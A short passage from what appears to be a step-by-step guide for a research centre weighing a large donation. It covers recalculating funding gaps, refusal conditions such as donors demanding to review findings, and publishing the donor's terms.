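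6. **Repeat the sum for a shared fortune.** If the donor is also behind a £300,000 grant, the gap is £650,000 and the target is £710,000. Reserves pass that only in the third year, so ask for a larger first payment or hire fewer people.
7. **Decide.** Refuse if the donor won't explain the source of the money, insists on reviewing findings or won't allow any reserve. Nobody loses a job, because the center still has its original £1 million.
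8. **Publish the donor's name, the amount and the terms.** Start looking for replacement money at least 12 months before the last payment runs out.
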